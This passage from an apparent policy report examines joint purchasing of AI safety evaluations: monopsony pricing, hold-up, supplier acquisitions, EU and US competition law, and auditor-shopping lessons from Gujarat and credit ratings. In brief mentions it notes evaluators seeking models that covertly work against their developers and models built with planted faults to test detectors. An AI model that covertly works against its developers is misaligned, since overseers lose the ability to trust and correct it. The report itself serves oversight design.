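The example assumes that a pool can't change how many people become evaluators. In practice, evaluation organisations may be reluctant to hire because their orders could disappear. *Assuring growth* (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024) lists weak demand among the main risks for companies developing tools to make AI safer. It proposes that the UK government spend £50 million on payments for results, such as prizes and advance market commitments, and seek matching money from private donors.

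Suppose the pool signs five-year contracts, evaluators respond by training new people, and the price then rises by $10,000 for each extra team instead of $20,000. The pool would hire 40 teams at $0.6 million each, which is as many as competing buyers would have hired, at 60% of the price. An increase of $12,000 per extra team would be low enough for the pool to hire as many teams as the five separate developers. A one-year contract probably wouldn't slow the price rise this much, since training a researcher may take longer than a year.

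A pool could also fix the price in advance. If it promises $0.8 million to every qualified team, 30 teams will offer to work, and the pool gains from hiring all of them because hiring one more no longer raises what it pays the others. The members gain $6 million instead of $8 million, so they would choose this only if they cared about having more evaluators next year.

A government has a further reason to buy more, because it can count benefits to the public. Suppose these add $0.4 million to the value of each team. A government that weighed all the benefits, including those to evaluators, would hire 60 teams at $1.4 million each, for $84 million. If it bargained as hard as a private monopsonist, it would hire only 30 at $0.8 million each, fewer than the five developers would have hired without it. Bargaining that hard, it would hire more than 40 teams only if it valued each one at more than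 $1.8 million. An agency that wants a larger market should therefore give its purchasing staff a target for the number of teams as well as a budget.

The danger is greatest when a pool buys nearly all of the evaluators' time at one price and renews its contracts every year. It is smaller for a shared test suite, because the pool needs only one suite whatever the price. Buyers who share only their requirements still compete to hire evaluators, so the price changes little.

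### Building for one customer

Hold-up, which can ruin a promise to buy a future tool, is also a risk for a supplier that adapts an existing product to one customer. Suppose an evaluator agrees to fit its monitoring software to a developer's internal systems for $5 million. The work costs the evaluator $3 million, and the adapted software is worth $8 million to the developer. Once the software is ready, the developer says its budget has changed and offers $1.5 million. The evaluator could sell a reworked version elsewhere for only $1 million, so it accepts and loses $1.5 million on the job.

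An evaluator that expects this may instead build something general that fits no developer well. Having another interested customer protects the evaluator. If a second developer would pay $4 million for the reworked version, the first can't push the price below that. A pool that includes every developer removes this protection, so its contracts need to be stronger than those of a developer buying alone.

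The simplest fix is to pay in stages. If the developer pays $1 million at each of three points during the work, the evaluator has covered its costs before the final $2 million is due. The developer can still refuse to make the last payment, but the evaluator won't have lost money by taking the job.

### Losing a large customer

Suppose an evaluator has $6 million in annual revenue, the same amount in annual costs, and $1 million in the bank. If it loses a client that provides 60% of its revenue, it will lose $300,000 a month and run out of money in just over three months. If the client provides 25%, the money will last eight months, which might be long enough to find a replacement. The evaluator also has more reason to fear giving bad news to a client that provides 60% of its revenue than to one that provides 25%.

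Scale AI, the training-data company that became the US AI Safety Institute's first outside evaluator, had many large clients, but several pulled back at almost the same time. Its agreement with the institute let a developer test a model once and choose whether to share the results with safety institutes around the world, according to FedScoop. Scale AI argued in *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* that governments would otherwise have to build their own costly testing operations.

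In June 2025, a few months after that agreement, Meta bought 49% of Scale for $14.3 billion and hired its founder. Google, Scale's largest customer, then planned to leave, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Google had spent about $150 million with Scale in 2024, or 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave. Competitors feared that Meta would learn their research priorities through Scale, which sometimes handled their prototypes.

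OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but said the wind-down had begun before Meta's investment (Metz 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). In July, Scale laid off about 200 employees, or 14% of its workforce, and 500 contractors. Its interim chief executive, Jason Droege, blamed changes in demand (Jackson 2025, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). By September, he was describing Scale as a growing company with a focus on government (Axios 2025, *Scale AI's Jason Droege*).

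These customers were leaving a data supplier, so the case is only indirect evidence about evaluators. But evaluators also see unreleased models, and a developer would have at least as much reason to distrust an evaluator that a competitor partly owned.

Public demand can change just as quickly. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. The Trump administration renamed it, and Axios reported that it was expected to turn from safety towards accelerating AI. The institute kept testing models, including China's DeepSeek, and later expanded the work, but no evaluator could have counted on that in early 2025. Cybersecurity assessors did lose demand when the Pentagon suspended the requirement they had hired staff to meet.

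### When a developer buys the supplier

Companies used Humanloop's platform to evaluate their AI products. Its customers included Gusto, Vanta and Duolingo, according to Y Combinator's *Humanloop*. On 13 August 2025 Humanloop (2025) announced that it was joining Anthropic and would close the platform on 8 September. Customers had 26 days to export their data before losing access to it permanently.

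Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and several engineers and researchers but did not technically acquire the company's assets or intellectual property (Bowden, 2025, *Anthropic Welcomes Humanloop Leadership and Talent to Its Team*). For Humanloop's customers, the effect was the same as a full takeover.

Neptune is a clearer case of a customer absorbing its supplier, although its software tracked model training and was not mainly a safety test. OpenAI had used the software for more than a year before agreeing to buy the company in December 2025. OpenAI planned to keep the tools for itself and wind down everyone else's access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025). Neptune had claimed more than 60,000 AI researchers as users (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

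Neptune (2025) gave customers of its hosted service about three months to leave, offered refunds for unused time, and promised not to transfer their content to OpenAI. It said it would delete any data they left behind. Customers who ran the software on their own machines each had to negotiate how long they could keep using it. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* confirms that the hosted service closed in March 2026.

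That same month, OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software attacks AI applications to find their weaknesses. According to OpenAI (2026), more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. *OpenAI acquiert une jeune pousse méconnue*, from the French technology site Clubic, reported that Google and Anthropic used them too. According to TechInformed's *OpenAI moves to bring Promptfoo into Frontier*, Promptfoo promised to stay open source, keep serving its customers and support models from many developers.

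Those promises may not last, but Promptfoo's users are better placed than Humanloop's were because they can keep a copy of the open-source code and maintain it themselves. A buyer group should ask for something similar, with a licence that stays valid if the vendor is sold. Neptune's customers with their own installations had the software but still needed an agreement to keep using it.

The market can also lose evaluators when companies that don't develop frontier models buy them. Haize Labs tested AI for the leading developers until Beacon, a Canadian holding company, bought it in September 2026. The team will now work on AI for Beacon's 45 software companies, whose customers range "from campgrounds to construction companies" (Dina, 2026, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’*). Deloitte had earlier bought Gryphon Scientific, which worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological and other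 weapons risks. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways took that purchase as evidence of a promising market. A large owner can give a small evaluator money and stability, but it can also move the experts to more profitable work.

### Remedies for thin demand

Minimum orders do the most to encourage evaluators to hire. Suppose an evaluator spends $0.6 million training a new team, which then earns $0.2 million a year above its running costs. The evaluator needs three years to recover the training cost, so hiring on a one-year contract with a vague promise of renewal is a bad bet. A three-year order with a cancellation fee of $0.4 million after the first year and $0.2 million after the second would protect it, but the buyers may be stuck with a mediocre team.

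Dividing the work among several winners also protects buyers when one supplier makes a mistake. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed hacking incidents in security tests overseen by one firm, Irregular, which had about 35 employees. Its chief executive blamed human error and time pressure for misconfigured controls, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with Irregular, Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reported. They may have been satisfied with the repair, but buyers with no other supplier would also have stayed.

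In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, but they have different jobs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will look for models that covertly work against their developers, while Goodfire will analyse models during training. If Apollo closed, Goodfire might not be able to take over. A backup evaluator needs enough paid work to stay familiar with the same systems, which could cost a buyer group nearly as much as a second contract.

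A revenue cap limits how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client. With a 25% cap, an evaluator needs at least four clients. New evaluators can't meet that, since their first client provides all of their revenue, so the cap should apply only after two or three years. A 25% cap also wouldn't have prevented Scale AI's troubles, because Google's share was only 17% and other customers pulled back too.

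Caps are also hard to apply to pools. If a pool of ten members counts as one client, it can't provide more than a quarter of a promising evaluator's work. If it counts as ten clients, an evaluator can meet the cap and still lose all ten when the pool dissolves. It makes more sense to count the pool as one client and allow it a higher share when it guarantees a year's notice.

Contracts can also provide for a change of owner. The supplier could promise to continue its service for 12 months after the company is sold. The same promise should apply if most of its key staff leave together, because a clause that covered only sales might not have applied to Humanloop. Banning the sale of the company to an AI developer would offer more protection but make it harder for startups to raise money, since investors often expect to get their money back through a sale and AI developers are among the companies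 most likely to buy these startups.

Wider membership steadies demand if the new members need the same product. Companies that deploy AI already pay for security testing and monitoring, so they would be natural members of a group that buys those tools. Insurers could bring in more customers for the tools once they can price AI risks. Deployers have little reason to buy tests for bioweapons risks, so the suppliers of those tests will still depend on developers, governments and donors. These suppliers most need long-term commitments to minimum orders.

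A pool that sets one price acts as a single buyer, so it has monopsony power even if it has 50 members. To limit this power, the pool could guarantee a minimum amount of work and leave members free to hire more teams on their own. An evaluator would then have steady orders from the pool and could sell its remaining time to whichever member offered the most.

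## When the buyers are competitors

A pool that leaves its members free to hire evaluators on their own is also easier to defend under competition law. That matters because the richest likely members, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell competing AI models. They have secrets to keep from one another, and any of them might prefer not to share a good test.

### Joint buying and buyer cartels

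The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels. In joint purchasing, buyers negotiate with a supplier together, often through a common representative, though each may sign its own contract. In a buyer cartel, buyers agree among themselves what to pay, how much to buy or whom to buy from, and then each negotiates alone.

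Joint purchasing is generally lawful unless it has harmful effects, but a cartel is illegal even if its members are small. In one of the Commission's examples, five recycling companies with 12% of the market for used mobile phones agree on a maximum price per phone and then bargain separately with the collectors who sell them. The Commission would not have to show that the agreement had any effect. Five AI developers would likewise be a cartel if they agreed to pay no more than $0.6 million for an evaluation team and then hired their teams separately.

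The penalties can be severe. In 2020 the Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating their negotiating strategies. By mid-2026, sellers were claiming more than €10 billion in damages, according to Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry*.

A buyer group can lower the risk by setting out its purpose and limits in a written agreement and by telling suppliers that it negotiates for its members, but neither step makes an unlawful arrangement lawful.

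These rules are awkward for developers that want to share only their requirements. Buyers that negotiate separately may not first agree among themselves on price, quantity, quality or other competitive terms. If five developers privately agreed to give every evaluator 20 business days and then each negotiated alone, a regulator might object. Evaluators would welcome 20 days, but the developers could just as easily agree in private on five. It would be safer for the group to negotiate the term openly with evaluators, or for each developer to decide independently to adopt AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard.

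An agreement not to buy from certain suppliers is not always illegal. The Commission gives the example of buyers that want to buy only sustainable products. Developers could probably agree to hire only evaluators that keep test questions secure, although the effects on competition would still matter.

An agreement to shut a rival out of the market for AI models is much more serious, and the Commission treats it as illegal by its nature. A group that controlled the only recognised biology test would run this risk if it refused to let a new developer use the test to keep that developer off the market. A moderate surcharge for latecomers would be easier to defend than a refusal.

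### The 15% level

The Commission considers a group unlikely to have market power if its members make no more than 15% of purchases in the market where they buy and no more than 15% of sales in the market where they compete. The leading AI developers would almost certainly exceed both levels. In the earlier example with 40 evaluation teams, a pool would reach 15% when it hired its sixth team.

The pool's market share depends on how regulators define the market, and for purchases they look at who else the suppliers could sell to. If biology evaluators could easily switch to working for drug companies when developers offered them less, the market would include that work and the pool's share would be smaller.

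A group with a share above 15% needs a closer assessment, but it is not automatically breaking the law. In one of the Commission's examples, 150 small retailers with a combined 23% share buy together. They would probably cause no harm, because two larger competitors hold 25% and 35%. The Commission is more worried about two supermarket chains with 60% of local sales that jointly buy products accounting for about 80% of their variable costs. The chains could easily coordinate their prices because their costs would be so similar and their rivals are small.

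Shared safety tests are unlikely to have that effect. If a developer spends $10 billion a year and contributes $1 million to a shared test suite, that contribution is 0.01% of its costs. The greater danger is to the evaluators who supply the tests. The Commission warns that powerful buyers can discourage suppliers from investing, especially suppliers that have already adapted their products to those buyers.

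*Getting Ready For a Group Discount* (Crowell & Moring, 2024) summarises four conditions under which a group that restricts competition can still be lawful. The purchase must produce real benefits, every restriction must be necessary for them, consumers must receive a fair share, and enough competition must remain. Savings alone would be a weak argument for a test suite, because its development is a fixed cost and companies are less likely to pass on savings in fixed costs to customers. A stronger argument would be that the suite would not otherwise exist and that it makes AI models safer for their users. As evidence, the group could use the sealed expert forecasts, suggested earlier, of when a tool would have arrived without the group.

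### American law without the old guidelines

US companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said the guidelines no longer reliably described their approach. They later opened a joint inquiry into new guidance, which the FTC said would build on the old version. Public comment closed in late May 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ, FTC Must Update Antitrust Guidelines to Uphold Sherman Act* (2026). AI Central's July commentary *The “Safety” Cartel* noted that the agencies had issued no replacement. In November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

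The withdrawal did not change the underlying law. US courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors on purchase prices as illegal without examining its effects. If the agreement is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project, they weigh its benefits against its harm. A company that loses a private lawsuit can owe three times the damages.

Together for Sustainability resembles a shared evaluator. It has more than 50 chemical companies as members and shares assessments and audits of their suppliers, according to Mondaq. But its members are checking other firms, while AI developers would be paying for checks on themselves.

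AI developers have asked for more protection. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, requested an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

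Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow cooperation on safety and offered to meet any developer with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that the department was considering updated guidance. Most of the experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but saw value in guidance.

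A joint purchase of tests should need less protection than Amodei requested. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a coordinated slowdown can look like an agreement to restrict output. A group that commissions a test that doesn't yet exist, however, adds a product to the market. The group could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the group's plan. Mondaq cautions that agency guidance governs only the agency's own enforcement, so a private company could still sue. A judge might find the guidance persuasive, though.

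The group should be careful about relying on safety as its legal defence. One of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies may offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefit, and cited a 1978 Supreme Court case in which professional engineers had banned competitive bidding. The engineers argued that the ban protected public safety, but the Court rejected the argument. Buyers would therefore be wise to point to the new product their purchase creates as well as the disasters it might prevent.

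### A lawful purchase and a doubtful one

Suppose five developers and a government institute hire an independent agent to commission the $10 million biology test suite. Their written agreement covers only this purchase, and the agent tells every bidder whom it represents. Each developer may buy other tests, sees only its own results and decides alone when to release its models. Developers outside the group can use the suite for a similar fee. This arrangement would probably be lawful in the EU and the US, although members with such large market shares would need legal advice.

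Suppose the same developers agree that none will release a model until all five have passed the suite. They also compare release dates so that they don't all need the evaluator in the same month. They may want to prevent an accident, but one slow developer could delay the other four, and customers would have to wait for products that could have competed with one another.

The developers could get much of the benefit without that agreement. Each could book the evaluator confidentially, and the evaluator could offer another week if its staff were busy. Each developer could decide independently not to release a model that fails the evaluation. If the public needs the same rule for everyone, a legislature can set it.

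### What rivals may learn from the pool

A shared purchase can unintentionally reveal members' plans to each other. The Commission suggests having a separate purchasing body collect members' data without passing on anyone's individual figures. If five developers need 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 biology tests next year, their agent can announce only the total of 20. The developer that needs six then knows that the others need 14 between them, but not how many each needs. If there were only two members, each could subtract its own number from the total to find the other's.

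Some of the agent's staff will still see sensitive information. The Commission recommends limiting access to small "clean teams" and having confidentiality rules that still apply when staff change employers. A developer's clean team should not include anyone who sets its prices or plans its releases.

A shared evaluator needs similar barriers, because it sees the models themselves. According to Clubic, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the work of the METR team embedded there. Anthropic also normally withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for other companies, though it says it can share it when the stakes justify doing so. Newer evaluators get less access until they have shown that they can keep secrets.

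These barriers can remove much of the saving from a pool. One biology team could serve all five developers in the earlier example, but if each developer insists on evaluators who have never worked for a competitor, five teams are needed. As a sensible compromise, the developers could share a team for ordinary tests and use separate teams for embedded work, where evaluators see much more.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who said information that companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had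 found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

That list helps, but a reader still has to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence. Pool members would be in the same position with every report on a competitor, even though they had helped pay for it.

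The group should decide before testing begins who will receive which results. Each developer could get its own full report, while the other members learn only which version of the suite the evaluator used and whether the test was complete. A score for an unreleased model should stay private, because competitors can infer from it how strong the next product will be.

Members should be able to share warnings about dangerous faults. In 2014 the US agencies said that companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaching competition law. Mondaq considers this a useful template for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but not for discussing capabilities or release dates. An evaluator that finds a way around one developer's safeguards could first give that developer time to fix the problem, then warn the others without naming the model.

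### When one buyer controls the tool

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how a single buyer's privileged access can damage trust in a test. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had funded it until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI later said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It kept some problems hidden from OpenAI, and said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the rest.

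This does not show that OpenAI cheated, but a developer that has a test's questions can learn which skills the test rewards, even if it never trains a model on them. Competitors without the questions can't prepare in the same way, so comparisons between its models and theirs become less convincing.

A hidden set of questions helps only if it is large enough. Suppose a model answers 80% of 250 questions that its developer has seen and 70% of 50 equally difficult hidden ones. That gap of ten percentage points could easily be chance, because the margin of error with so few hidden questions is about 14 points. With 300 hidden questions, the margin would fall to about seven points, and the same gap would be good evidence that access had helped. A pool should pay for the larger set, name its funders from the start, give all developers the same access, and put any ban on training in the contract.

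Ownership can cause a similar problem without any exclusive contract. After Meta bought almost half of Scale AI, Scale could still sell to Meta's rivals, but they had less reason to trust it with their prototypes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. The contract with a shared evaluator could also bar developers from owning shares in it.

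A complete ban on connected investors would be hard to apply. AI Central puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, and Amazon and other large technology companies also own stakes in AI developers. A more practical rule might require the evaluator to disclose anyone who owns more than 5% of it. If a member or one of its major investors bought a stake that large, the other members could recover their data and leave without a penalty.

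Exclusive access sometimes has a good security reason. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a consortium access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Giving everyone such a model would also give it to attackers. Still, AI Central cites a commentator's argument that this exclusivity could unlawfully restrain trade. A buyer group with a dangerous tool could publish its admission rules and let an independent security expert decide who meets them. Members would then find it harder to use security as an excuse to exclude a competitor.

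### What rival governments could buy together

Rival governments may distrust each other far more than AI developers do, but they share some needs. None of them wants a terrorist group to use an AI model to make a bioweapon, and each wants to know whether its own developers can control their systems. They could buy tools for these purposes together without showing each other their models.

| Product | What rivals could buy together | What each would keep to itself |
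|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Code that each can inspect | Its own tests and results |
| Fault detectors | Small models with planted faults, to check whether the detectors work | Detectors fitted to its own models |
| Tests of bioweapons or cyberattack skills | General methods and safety rules | Questions, answers and scores |
| Devices for checking how people use AI chips | The design and a batch of devices | Details of the work its data centres do |

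Tests of dangerous skills are the hardest to share because they can help an attacker. A good test of whether a model can shut down a power grid also lets engineers measure their progress towards building one that can. Two governments could agree that such a test must use an isolated computer and include a trained person for comparison, then write the questions separately.

The nuclear test-ban treaty is a partial precedent. Its member states, which include the US, Russia and China, jointly finance a worldwide network of sensors that can detect nuclear explosions. Each can analyse the data itself, so they don't have to trust one another's reports. A shared AI tool should work the same way, with each government free to inspect the code and run its own copy at home.

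Hardware is harder to trust because a supplier or a rival government could alter it secretly. Each government could pick some devices at random and take them apart. If five devices in a batch of 100 have hidden changes, a random 20 would have a 68% chance of including at least one of them. Dismantling 45 raises the chance to 95%, so the governments would have to order many spares. These figures assume that an engineer who opens an altered device will recognise the change.

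Using a device inside another country's data centre would be harder still. Nuclear inspectors have developed equipment that gives a yes-or-no answer without revealing a warhead's secret details. A comparable AI device might report only whether a data centre was training a new model. The host government would want proof that the device could not send out anything else, and the visiting government would want proof that the host could not fake the device's answer.

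Two governments that aren't ready for this could start by buying software that each would use at home to test its own models. A neutral body could hold the money and pay the supplier in stages, after engineers from each government had checked the code. If relations broke down halfway through, both governments would keep the finished code without having revealed anything about their own models. Sanctions or export controls might still prohibit the purchase, so lawyers on both sides would need to approve the list of products before anyone invited bids.

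## When the buyer wants a favourable result or may misuse the tool

Unlike rival governments checking each other's data centres, a developer that buys an audit of its own models may prefer a favourable result to an accurate one, because a bad report can delay a release, worry customers and attract regulators. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, it has a good chance of getting a favourable result, even when nobody is dishonest.

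### How a developer finds a lenient auditor

Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing it. A developer that hires one auditor gets an undeserved pass 20% of the time. If it hires five and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one passes the model is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten auditors it is 89%.

This makes every certificate less informative. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have such a fault, and sound models always pass. If each developer uses one auditor, 900 sound models and 20 faulty ones pass, so about 2% of certified models are faulty. If developers with faulty models try up to five auditors each, 67 faulty models pass and the share rises to 7%.

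The 67% figure assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent. If they all use the same test, they will tend to miss the same faults, and a developer gains little by trying another auditor. But a developer that already knows which auditor is lenient needs only one attempt. A public register of audits that auditors sign before starting work would reveal failed attempts, but it would not reveal that the developer knew which auditor was lenient.

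Auditors can also become more lenient to keep their clients. An honest report pays for the auditor only if

dL > qR

where d is the chance that somebody catches a false report, L what the auditor then loses, q the chance that an honest bad report costs it the client, and R the future profit from that client. Say the client is worth $2 million and would leave half the time, so honesty costs $1 million on average. If a regulator re-checks one audit in five and a dishonest auditor loses $3 million when caught, leniency costs only $0.6 million. The regulator would have to re-check more than a third of all audits, or stop the developer from dropping its auditor.

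The Illinois audit law forbids payments that depend on the results, but the developer can still hire another auditor the following year. Even evaluators who take no money want to keep their access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

Some evaluators do publish unwelcome findings. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought, among other things, that Anthropic's survey of how people used the model was too small and too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. This is only one case, and METR is funded mostly by donations. An evaluator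 that earned 60% of its income from Anthropic would have risked much more by publishing the same review.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to reduce this bias comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the firm's licence for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly $800, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

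Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

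- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

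Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated the auditors' readings at plants under the old rules. For particles in the air, the auditors had reported 7% of readings over the legal limit, while the researchers found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeated ones. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

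The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't fully explain the improvement.

The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, released less into the water. Part of that drop comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

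Because Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another, since auditors would pocket the higher fees if nobody re-checked their work, and would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. Some false reporting continued even with all four changes in place. Auditors placed 39% of their particle readings just below the limit, while repeat visits found only 14% there.

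Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes. This version kept random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks, which J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes as some of the changes from the experiment.

A buyer group could do much of this for tests that can be repeated. It could save a copy of each model and have another evaluator rerun a random fifth of the tests on it. A judgement about whether a developer's managers take warnings seriously is much harder to re-check, because two honest auditors could disagree. Gujarat also had 34 to 42 audit firms to draw from each year. But if only three evaluators are qualified to test a model's biology skills, a developer can guess who will get the job and stay friendly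 with all three.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the financial crisis, banks that packaged mortgages into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more accommodating agency if an analyst doubted that a package deserved the top grade. Losing that work would have been expensive for the agency. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. The three largest agencies' annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007. A Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee found that they had let Wall Street influence their analysis.

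The statistical evidence fits this account but is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat. *Credit Rating Crisis 2009* (2009) found that slices of complex mortgage products rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later. One explanation is that issuers showed investors only the highest rating they could find, though riskier slices might have had a single rating for other reasons. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison between a rating agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

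Mistakes took much longer to discover than in Gujarat, where a second team typically arrived within days. Scholl estimates that the penalties for bad ratings took about a decade to arrive, and they never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. AI auditors could face even weaker discipline, since a dangerous model may do no visible harm until long after its auditor has been paid, or may do harm that nobody traces back to the fault.

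In 2008, New York's attorney general and the credit rating agencies agreed that banks would pay for ratings in advance. A bank then had to pay even if it disliked the result, but it could still choose a more generous agency for its next bond.

### Who pays and who assigns

Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would separate developers from assessors more completely by choosing and paying the assessors itself. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would manage contributions from the developers and any from philanthropists. Assessors would need a record of testing AI systems and good internal security. They would be assigned to a different developer after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference.

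How assessors are chosen matters more than whether developers pool their money. If five developers each put $2 million into a fund that pays the invoices, but still pick their own assessors, each developer can keep trying assessors until one passes its model. Every assessor also knows that the developer will decide whether to hire it again, so the chance of an undeserved pass is still 67%.

A partial right to refuse can do nearly as much damage. Suppose one of five assessors passes 60% of faulty models and the other four each pass 10%.

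| Who decides | Chance that a faulty model passes |
|---|---|
| The fund draws one assessor at random | 20% |
| The fund draws at random, but the developer may reject two | 40% |
| The developer chooses | 60% |

The developer in the table knows which assessor is lenient and rejects the others until that one is named. A developer may have a good reason to object, for example if the assessor also works for a competitor. The fund's manager should rule on objections and publish how many each developer makes.

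Rotation is a weaker safeguard. Gujarat already limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, but they still reported false results because the plant chose the next auditor. Rotation is more useful if the fund chooses every assessor, since it stops an assessor from growing too close to one company's staff.

The fund's manager could become reluctant to offend contributors. If five developers each provide $20 million a year and one can leave after a harsh report, the manager risks losing a fifth of the budget every time it appoints a strict assessor. Contributions should therefore be binding for several years, or compulsory. The manager's independence also needs protection over time. The developers' AI Safety Fund, for example, began with an outside manager but is now run by the developers' own association.

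Koivula and Tlaie's proposal sets no rule on who would see the results. A sensible rule would be to send the complete report to the developer and the fund on the same day, and to a regulator if there is one. The developer could correct factual mistakes and ask for redactions, but could not block the report. The fund would publish a summary and a list of every assessment it had started, so that nobody could quietly abandon one that was going badly. The fund would also need money for re-checks. If it paid for 20 assessments at $1 million each and repeated four at half the price, the re-checks would add $2 million, or 10%.

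### What developers agreed to in late 2026

No such fund exists, so leading developers still choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. The agreements that followed differ considerably.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. According to the news outlet CNA, Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR may publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted information. UA.News reports that Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues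 who work on the same risks. According to Reuters, METR has said its report will describe the scope and limits of its access. METR had less freedom in its earlier Frontier Risk Report, published five months before the announcement, because it needed each company's approval to disclose any of that company's nonpublic information.

Anthropic offers these terms only to METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier.

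The four evaluators that OpenAI signed up in November each have a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
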